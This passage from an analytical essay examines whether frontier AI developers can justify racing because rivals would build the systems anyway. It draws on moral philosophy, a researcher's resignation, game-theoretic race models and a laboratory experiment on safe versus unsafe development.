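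A more basic difficulty for AI companies is that MacAskill's argument is about job vacancies, where one engineer taking the job means another doesn't get it. The number of frontier AI systems isn't fixed in this way. If A builds its system, B still builds one, and the world has both. "Somebody else will build it" would excuse A only if B's system took the place of A's, and here it is an additional system. A researcher employed by A can use the excuse more plausibly than A can, because A would probably hire someone else to do the work.

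### When every developer has the same excuse

Suppose developers A, B and C each justify continuing by saying that the other two will continue anyway. Each may be right about the others, yet together they produce the danger that all three say they want to avoid. Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, so neither person made a difference. Parfit argues that they harmed him together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. By that standard, A, B and C can't all be innocent. It is hard for A to use the others' behaviour as an excuse if it has never tried to reach an agreement with them, though the standard doesn't require A to stop while they continue.

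People seem to use the excuse less readily when those around them condemn the act. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports experiments in which subjects did not use it when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else might have done so in their place. These laboratory choices were far removed from a decision about a frontier model, but they fit Grace's point that people often coordinate without a treaty, simply because something is "not done". A developer who refuses in public may help create such a norm, which would weaken everyone else's excuse.

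The excuse should also carry less weight for people who are hard to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose a model that predicts people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. By that measure, a leading lab with many chips and staff with rare skills has a weaker excuse than a small lab that trails it.

### The case for taking part

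Amodei starts from the same competition and argues that a careful company can improve how its rivals behave. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says explicitly that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Others can use the safety methods a company publishes, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract staff. When recruits join because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

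The invented numbers show how much influence this argument requires. If A leaves the field, only B's 15% risk remains. If A stays and builds its safer design, the total risk is 16.7%, assuming the two risks are independent. A's participation therefore makes the world slightly more dangerous unless its example lowers B's risk to about 13.3%. A 13% chance that B copies the whole safer design would be enough. If A stays and builds its ordinary system instead, its influence would have to cut B's risk to below 5.6%, which is a large reduction to expect from a good example.

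If only the first system matters, taking part is safer than leaving. If A leaves, B builds that system and the risk is 15%, while even A's ordinary system would lower it to 10%. So someone who defends a careful company's presence at the frontier has to believe either that only the first system matters or that the company changes what its rivals do.

Amodei's other reason is that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Arab News reported that his essay calling for pacing described Anthropic's course as a "middle way" between building the technology too fast and not building it, which could leave it to authoritarian powers. This is a serious argument against all American companies stopping while China continues. It is a much weaker argument that any particular company is needed, because if Anthropic closed, several American rivals would still be at the frontier,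 within a few months of one another.

### Whether safety practices have spread

The best evidence for the race to the top is the history of frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish their own.

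So a practice that began at one company became standard within a year or so. It is less clear that Anthropic's example caused this. The British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and governments collected the promises at Seoul. The policies may also have spread because they require little of a company until a model crosses one of the thresholds. Companies adopted the policies more readily than they accepted the restrictions. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its policy in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

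Amodei's offer of September 2026 is a more recent test. He promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said that he would commit to similar oversight. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman was quick to imitate the offer, at least in words, but both companies were under heavy public pressure that month. Accepting an outside evaluator is also a much smaller burden than a six-month delay. The episode suggests that rivals will copy safety practices that burden them little, but it is weak evidence on whether *p*, the chance that B copies a design that delays it by half a year, is anywhere near 38%.

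### Whether taking part sped up the field

The leading AI companies have often grown out of one another, partly because their founders feared a less careful rival. The belief that somebody else will build AI has therefore helped to increase the number of companies building it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 former OpenAI staff, including Amodei, founded Anthropic, partly out of concern about safety.

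OpenAI's effect on the pace is easy to see in its release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google, which had kept its best chatbots away from the public, announced a competitor within ten weeks. Anthropic's effect, which Amodei concedes, is harder to separate from everyone else's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much later today's systems would have arrived without Anthropic, so the downside of the race to the top is about as uncertain as the benefit.

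Amodei also says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a company could slow down somewhat and keep part of its influence. Grace suggests laboratories could also publish less of the research that helps their competitors advance. They could still publish safety methods, as long as they can tell the two kinds of research apart. This is often difficult because a technique that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful.

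### The case for leaving

Grace's list of ways to slow AI down begins with not devoting one's life or millions of dollars to advancing it. She argues that a system that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else is worthless to them, and that they would build it only by mistake. This argument answers the objection if developers can be convinced of the danger, but it is less help with those who already see it and carry on.

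On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry over this reasoning. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that nobody else would act as responsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

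In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which translated much of his thread, he argued that trying to solve AI safety at speed should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. This shifts the burden of proof to the racing developer, which has to show that it cannot reach an agreement with its rivals. Coxon was optimistic that American laboratories could reach one.

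Some of Coxon's colleagues accepted the danger but drew the opposite conclusion. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But he also thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. Staying is easier to defend by MacAskill's subtraction if a less careful person would take his place. Coxon's own case also supports part of Amodei's theory, because Anthropic's reputation for safety drew him there from OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

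Coxon's departure probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, because the company can hire other pretraining researchers. The departure's side effects were much larger. His post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hardly anyone had heard of Coxon, although Glover had assumed that a refusal would have a great effect only if it came from somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell.

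He deserves only part of the credit for the change. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had called for ways to slow automated AI development, and Altman had said that developers might need to slow down. The summer's break-ins had also already alarmed people. People also took him seriously because he had helped build the models. Someone who had refused to join the industry would have had a cleaner record but probably a much smaller audience.

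## Estimating how much competition reduces safety

The calculations for the invented case treat each system's percentage risk as fixed. But a company decides how long to test its system and which safeguards to add, and it may test for less time or add fewer safeguards because a rival is close. Part of each percentage may therefore be due to competition.

The size of that part matters to the objection because A's reason to hurry was that its 10% risk is lower than B's 15%. If hurrying pushes A's risk above 15%, that reason disappears, even if only the first system matters. Direct evidence from companies is scarce, so most estimates come from mathematical models. These models can show what makes a race dangerous, but the percentages they produce are only as reliable as their inputs.

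### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

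A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, so it would succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

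*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. So the leader can afford a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. The paper gives the same formula.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The second team then gains nothing by undercutting the leader, because its expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it does and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it doesn't. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 0.8. The second team loses in both cases, but the leader still cuts corners because the second team might.

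The same model can also be used to argue against racing, because the leader can make disaster less likely by accepting a loss. If there are only two teams, the gap is 0.2, and the leader commits to complete safety whatever happens, the second team can win with a safety level of just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The probability of disaster is then about 0.2, compared with 0.6 or 0.8 when the leader competes to stay ahead. This result requires that the second team believes the commitment and that no third team is close enough to undercut the second.

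The probabilities in these examples look extreme because the model's safety scale runs from certain disaster to no risk of disaster. The invented case has milder numbers. If only the first system matters, B can finish in month 3 with an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, or hold back and let A finish its safer system in month 6 with a 98% chance. B prefers to hurry if 0.85 > 0.98(1 − *e*), which is true when *e* is above about 0.13. This means B only has to mind A's safe win about 13% as much as it would mind a catastrophe, and ordinary commercial rivalry could be enough for that.

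### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. The table shows the results of their formulas for a race in which capability and safety vary over equally wide ranges.

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
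| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the paper's model, more enmity between teams and more teams both make disaster more likely, with one exception. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

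Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about where they stand, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut its precautions. In 2013 the paper could describe AI researchers as close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies now test one another's models within days of release and know that their rivals are a few months away, so their situation is closer to the last column.

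This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Races in this model are usually more dangerous when they are more "decisive", meaning that a small advantage does more to improve a state's chance of winning. If capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, so in other races making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private.

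An official who wants laboratories to disclose more about their progress would want to know how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when success requires a search through many ideas. Frontier AI has elements of both. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, because each side then relies partly on the other's precautions. The AI race would therefore be more dangerous if A's and B's systems each add their own risk.

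A longer lead isn't always safer either, although the formula *d*/*e* implies it is. In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues say that a larger gap raises the risk in this model when enmity is high.

The original model also makes other simplifications. Each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas other models, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, let firms observe and respond to each other. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and the losers earn nothing from theirs. Real companies can profit without finishing first, which should make them less desperate to win, but several of them can also cause disasters. In the model, safety always slows a team down, even though a safeguard that makes a product more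 reliable may help to sell it. The journal version, by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), makes its practical advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

### Separating the causes of excess speed

If racing companies go too fast, the right remedy depends on the cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to separate the possible causes. Gan models three laboratories going through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time before the models become dangerous. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

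The laboratories have three reasons to go fast. They discount the future, so they prefer to collect their rewards sooner. Each ignores the harm that a catastrophe would do to the other two. And they compete for a commercial prize, which they are more likely to win if they arrive earlier.

Gan measures these pressures by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. He calls this the hurdle. For a racing laboratory it is

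*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories (3), *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is how strongly the contest rewards a month's head start (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). Discounting contributes 0.25% to the hurdle, ignored harm to others 0.5% and the contest 7.5%, which makes about 8.3% a month. If all three laboratories followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, only discounting would remain. They would then accept a month's delay for one thirty-third of that reduction in danger.

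The effects on speed and risk are as follows. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months.

| What drives the laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pressures | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No ignored harm, but still a contest | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but still ignored harm | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
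| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest alone closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. But if the laboratories first count the harm they do to one another, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm is three times as responsive to any reward for speed, including the prize.

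These estimates rest on untested assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes his inputs as illustrative. He calculated how strongly the contest would have to reward speed by assuming that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. He acknowledges that this assumption largely determines how much of the hurdle the contest accounts for.

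The answer also depends on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, making ignored harm the larger cause. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, would make the laboratories choose the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, but he expects the risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates.

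Readers should also treat the large benefit of the common rule with caution, because the laboratories in the model lose little by waiting. The model leaves out the revenue they would earn from customers along the way, and they discount the future by only 3% a year. They therefore do almost no capability research for nearly six years, which investors would be unlikely to fund. The last row of the table, where the delay can't exceed 12 months, is more relevant to a real negotiation, and there the risk falls only from 75% to 47%.

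Gan also tests whether more safety research would be enough. His main model fixes it at 5% of each laboratory's computing power. When he raises it to 25% for everyone, the laboratories respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and spend all their remaining computing power on capability research. The risk still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the same safety work under a common rule would reduce it to 4.1%. He applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six American companies promised to audit their safety controls. In his model, the accord can make development safer, but it doesn't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

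If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that real publications arrive late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too. Openness therefore has a drawback for a developer worried about followers, but so does secrecy, because it preserves the lead that makes the race worth winning.

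### Splitting the industry into more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

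They also find that when the market grows past a critical size, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. This is the "somebody else will build it" excuse, and in the model it can keep a whole industry in a race that no firm would want to run alone.

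The same threshold complicates proposals to limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on which side of the threshold the industry is on. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can also put more into safety. Officials who want to restrict chips should therefore consider how many firms would share them.

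Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the number of laboratories, although in his model each new laboratory brings its own computing power. The model puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Four laboratories already race as fast as the model allows, so adding a fifth wouldn't speed them up, and removing it wouldn't slow them down. Its departure would reduce the danger only if each laboratory's system added its own fixed amount of risk.

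Models differ on whether more competitors are worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper that finds the opposite, so the disagreement comes from how the models describe the danger. An adviser can be fairly confident that rivalry itself adds risk, but much less confident about how a fourth or fifth rival changes that risk.

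### An experiment with pairs of players

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company competing with one other player to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development.

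| Player's choice | Steps forward | Points if the opponent plays Safe | Points if the opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. The winner, or either player after a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

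Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%.

The scoring may explain some of this. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, they tie and get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once while the other always chooses Safe wins outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% group, and can expect about 99 points. Players therefore still had an incentive to take a single risk, even though constant risk-taking could bring a severe penalty.

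In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the odds that a player chose Unsafe from the second round onwards were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The link is weaker in the planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and about a quarter higher in another (*p* = 0.113). A simpler version, which doesn't separate the situations players were in, shows a weak association in the opposite direction. The researchers caution that these associations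 don't show that falling behind caused players to choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind. Another possible explanation is that, under the rules, only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player heading for defeat risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. But a company that loses the race to build AI could still be harmed by a catastrophe caused by the winner or by its own rushed system.

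The players differed from companies in other ways too. They had two minutes for each decision and no engineers, customers, boards or regulators. They could see every choice their opponent made and the risk their opponent had accumulated, which companies try to hide. Their setbacks harmed nobody else, so the experiment reproduced the contest in Gan's model but not the harm to others that makes it so dangerous. Every player had a rival, so the results can't show how much more careful people would have been without one.

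The finding most likely to carry over to companies is that players responded to an opponent's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. OpenAI's 2025 provision for relaxing its requirements in response to a rival follows the same logic. But unlike the players, a company can decide in advance which safeguards it won't relax and give somebody the authority to enforce that decision.

In the invented case, A's adviser would probably learn more from A's records than from any of these percentages. The records may show which tests A shortened or dropped after B announced a release date. A's safety staff could then estimate how far below 10% the risk would be if A restored those tests, and how many weeks that would take. If most of the reduction came from the first few weeks, A could get that much without using up its three-month lead.

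## Whether a rival would stop if you stopped

Building the safer design would take A longer than its lead over B, so whether A should choose it depends largely on whether B would wait too. B would press ahead only if the payoffs have a particular structure, but objectors usually assume that it would.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to stop or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows how good each outcome is for A on an arbitrary scale. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

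| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10 | 1 |
| A races | 8 | 4 |

If B will stop with probability *q*, A can expect 10*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 9*q* from stopping and 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 4*q* from racing. Stopping is better when *q* is above 0.6.

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Both sides stop in one and race in the other. A company would rather stop if it is sure its rival will, but it may race out of fear that the rival won't.

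If the payoff for racing alone is 12 instead of 8, racing is worth 4 + 8*q*, which is more than the 1 + 9*q* from stopping, whatever B does. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Both companies race and get 4, although each would get 10 if both stopped. Trust doesn't help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would stop.

An objector who says "B will race whatever we do" is making a claim about what B would gain by racing alone. That gain depends on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up, whether B's own rushed system would endanger B, and how long B could race before A noticed and responded. The more B's system endangers B, the more the situation resembles a stag hunt.

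If the danger is small enough, both sides do better by racing, so there is no dilemma. For their race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that playing safe together leaves players better off than taking risks together only when the maximum chance of a setback exceeds about 13%. Taking risks together was therefore the better joint choice for the group with a maximum of 10%, but not for the groups with 60% and 90%.

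Leading developers say they would prefer to pause if their rivals did too, which would make the race a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause, and he replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements are only weak evidence of a stag hunt, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would stop if they did.

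### Which game A and B are playing

The payoffs for the invented case follow from its percentages if only the first system matters. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. "Waiting" means choosing the safer design. With *e* = 0.1, A's expected payoffs are:

| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.98 | 0.765 |
| A hurries | 0.90 | 0.90 |

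A should wait if the chance that B waits is above 0.135 ÷ 0.215, or about 63%. This threshold is 38% with no enmity, as before, and 86% with an enmity of 0.5.

B's position is different because waiting would mean giving up its only chance to win. Even if A is certain to wait, B hurries once its enmity is above the earlier figure of about 0.13. A prefers that both wait at any level of enmity, since it would still finish first, with a 2% risk instead of 10%. A leader who wonders whether a follower would stop should therefore be careful about assuming that the follower has the same incentives.

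### When stopping is permanent

Real companies watch each other and adjust their choices over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each develop their technology at a fixed speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced firm's technology determines the *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster may arrive, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have built.

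Each firm weighs the hazard against the growth in its profit from further scaling, treating its rival's technology as fixed. If further scaling would raise its profit by 30% a year and the hazard is 20% a year, the firm continues. Once the hazard passes 30%, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stops too.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point. Suppose B is the only firm still developing when the hazard reaches 30%. The danger now outweighs the extra profit, so B stops. A can predict this, so it knows that if it stops, B will immediately stop too. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

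Competition still makes the firms accept more danger. In one numerical example, the paper's formulas imply that a firm would stop at a hazard of 0.43 per period if its rival had never started. Two evenly matched firms would continue until the hazard reached 0.80, because getting slightly ahead of an equal rival wins extra customers.

If A stops first, B keeps improving its technology and taking A's profits until it finds out, and the disaster can still happen. If that delay is expected to be long enough, each firm prefers to keep racing as long as the other does. Endless racing is then self-enforcing, although it also remains possible that both firms stop.

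How fast must the news be? For a firm whose own development raises its profit at rate *α*, whose rival's development lowers it at rate *β*, and who discounts the future at rate *r*, Fudenberg and Koh find that stopping first is worthwhile if news arrives at a rate above

*rα* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*),

where *λ* is the hazard. In their example this comes to 1/15, so the average delay can be as long as 15 periods. Doubling the hazard extends that to 35, because a more dangerous race is worth less to the firms still in it. Slow news alone is therefore a fairly mild obstacle in this example, as long as each firm is sure that the other would respond sensibly once it heard.

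### How much trust is enough

A firm usually isn't sure whether its rival would stop if it did. In the second half of the paper, each firm may be a type that never stops, and its rival can't tell whether it is. Trust is the probability a firm gives to its rival being the sensible type rather than the type that never stops. The model has three zones.

- With low trust, nobody stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain to come eventually.
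- With medium trust, sensible firms can all stop at once, or all race for ever. Either expectation confirms itself, but nobody is willing to go first.
- With high trust, a firm will go first rather than race for ever. Two sensible firms may still fail to stop, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises.

With the paper's example numbers and an average delay of two periods, the medium zone runs from about 9% to 17%. If trust is 50%, two sensible firms have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever.

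These cutoffs are so low because the example's hazard implies a 63% chance of disaster in a single period, which makes it worth stopping even when the rival is unreliable. Milder inputs raise the cutoffs. Suppose *α* is 10% a year, *β* is 5%, the discount rate is 10%, the hazard is 15% and the average delay is one year. The formulas then leave no medium zone, and every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster unless trust exceeds about a third. That is still lower than the 60% in the simple table, mainly because the model assumes that two firms earn safe profits for ever if they both stop.

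One would expect faster detection to help, but at low levels of trust it can first do harm. Firms can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. Faster news makes it safer to go first. It also makes it cheaper to cheat on the known date, because a firm can carry on racing until it has confirmed that its rival really stopped, and it loses little by waiting for the confirmation. If both firms do this, there is never anything to confirm. With trust at about 8% in the paper's example, the results are:

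| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 periods | Sensible firms can stop together, or race for ever |
| 1 period | Everyone races for ever |
| Half a period | A firm may stop first, so endless racing is no longer certain |

The improvement in the last row is modest. Even with instant detection, the paper's bound allows up to a 30% chance that two sensible firms never stop. So better monitoring can't make up for an almost complete lack of trust, and a partial improvement in monitoring is most useful if at least one firm is prepared to stop first.

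The results also depend on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If a company has built a system that could escape its control or fall into the wrong hands, the danger continues after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm should then stop only once its profit growth is below the yearly *increase* in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the hazard rises by 2 percentage points a year. When the hazard is 5%, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 20%, so the firm stops. When the hazard is 25%, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.30, or about 7%, so the firm continues. It is easier to get a firm to stop before the danger becomes severe, because the firm still has more future profit to protect.

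### When a firm can pause and resume

A company that pauses can normally start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's September paper responding to Amodei's call for pacing, allows for this by letting each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capabilities are at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, the hazard is positive and may grow with the gap, and pausing doesn't remove it until safety has caught up.

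If the two firms start level with each other and with safety, they can race at speed 1 or pace themselves at speed *g*. At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profit at rate *α* and its rival's lowers it at rate *β*, so both firms' profits grow at *α* − *β* when they race together. When they pace together, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no danger. The value of each course, per unit of current profit, is:

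pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*ₑ)

Here *λ*ₑ is the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is with the real, changing hazard. Pacing is at least as good as racing when

*λ*ₑ ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If safety advances at half the maximum speed and *α* − *β* is 4% a year, the cutoff is 2% a year. An estimated 10% chance of catastrophe over five years of racing implies an effective hazard of roughly 2.1% a year, just above the cutoff.

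There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 10% and *β* is 6%, this cutoff is 5% a year, and the regions are as follows.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Race; they can't sustain joint pacing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5% a year | Pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

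The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up all the growth from its own development, and its rival doesn't offset any of that loss by slowing down too. Slowing down alone can still be worthwhile for a firm that is ahead, because its speed determines the danger for everyone. It can pause safely until its rival catches up. Two firms that are exactly level don't have this option, since either can increase the danger by itself.

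The middle region is a stag hunt, and one of the paper's examples shows how little the leader can risk by slowing down. A leader with a slight advantage gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit if it races. If it slows down and lets the follower draw level, it gets 0.340 if the follower keeps racing, and the same formulas give 0.370 if the follower slows down too. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to do the same.

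But pacing requires the leader to give up its lead, which supporters of pacing rarely mention. In this equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. A company may refuse to give up its lead if it believes that lead protects the world, or if it competes with an authoritarian state. The equilibrium strategy also doesn't always lead to pacing. If capabilities are already far above what safety research can handle, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to race permanently.

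Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed, for instance, the cutoffs for a constant hazard would fall to 1% and 2.5%. So an official can make a rival's cooperation more likely by funding safety research, even without influence over the rival. That only works if the research keeps up with capabilities, and the model assumes that the research advances at a fixed rate.

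### Capabilities that a rival can't see

AI companies often use new models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing then gains a lead before its rival can respond.

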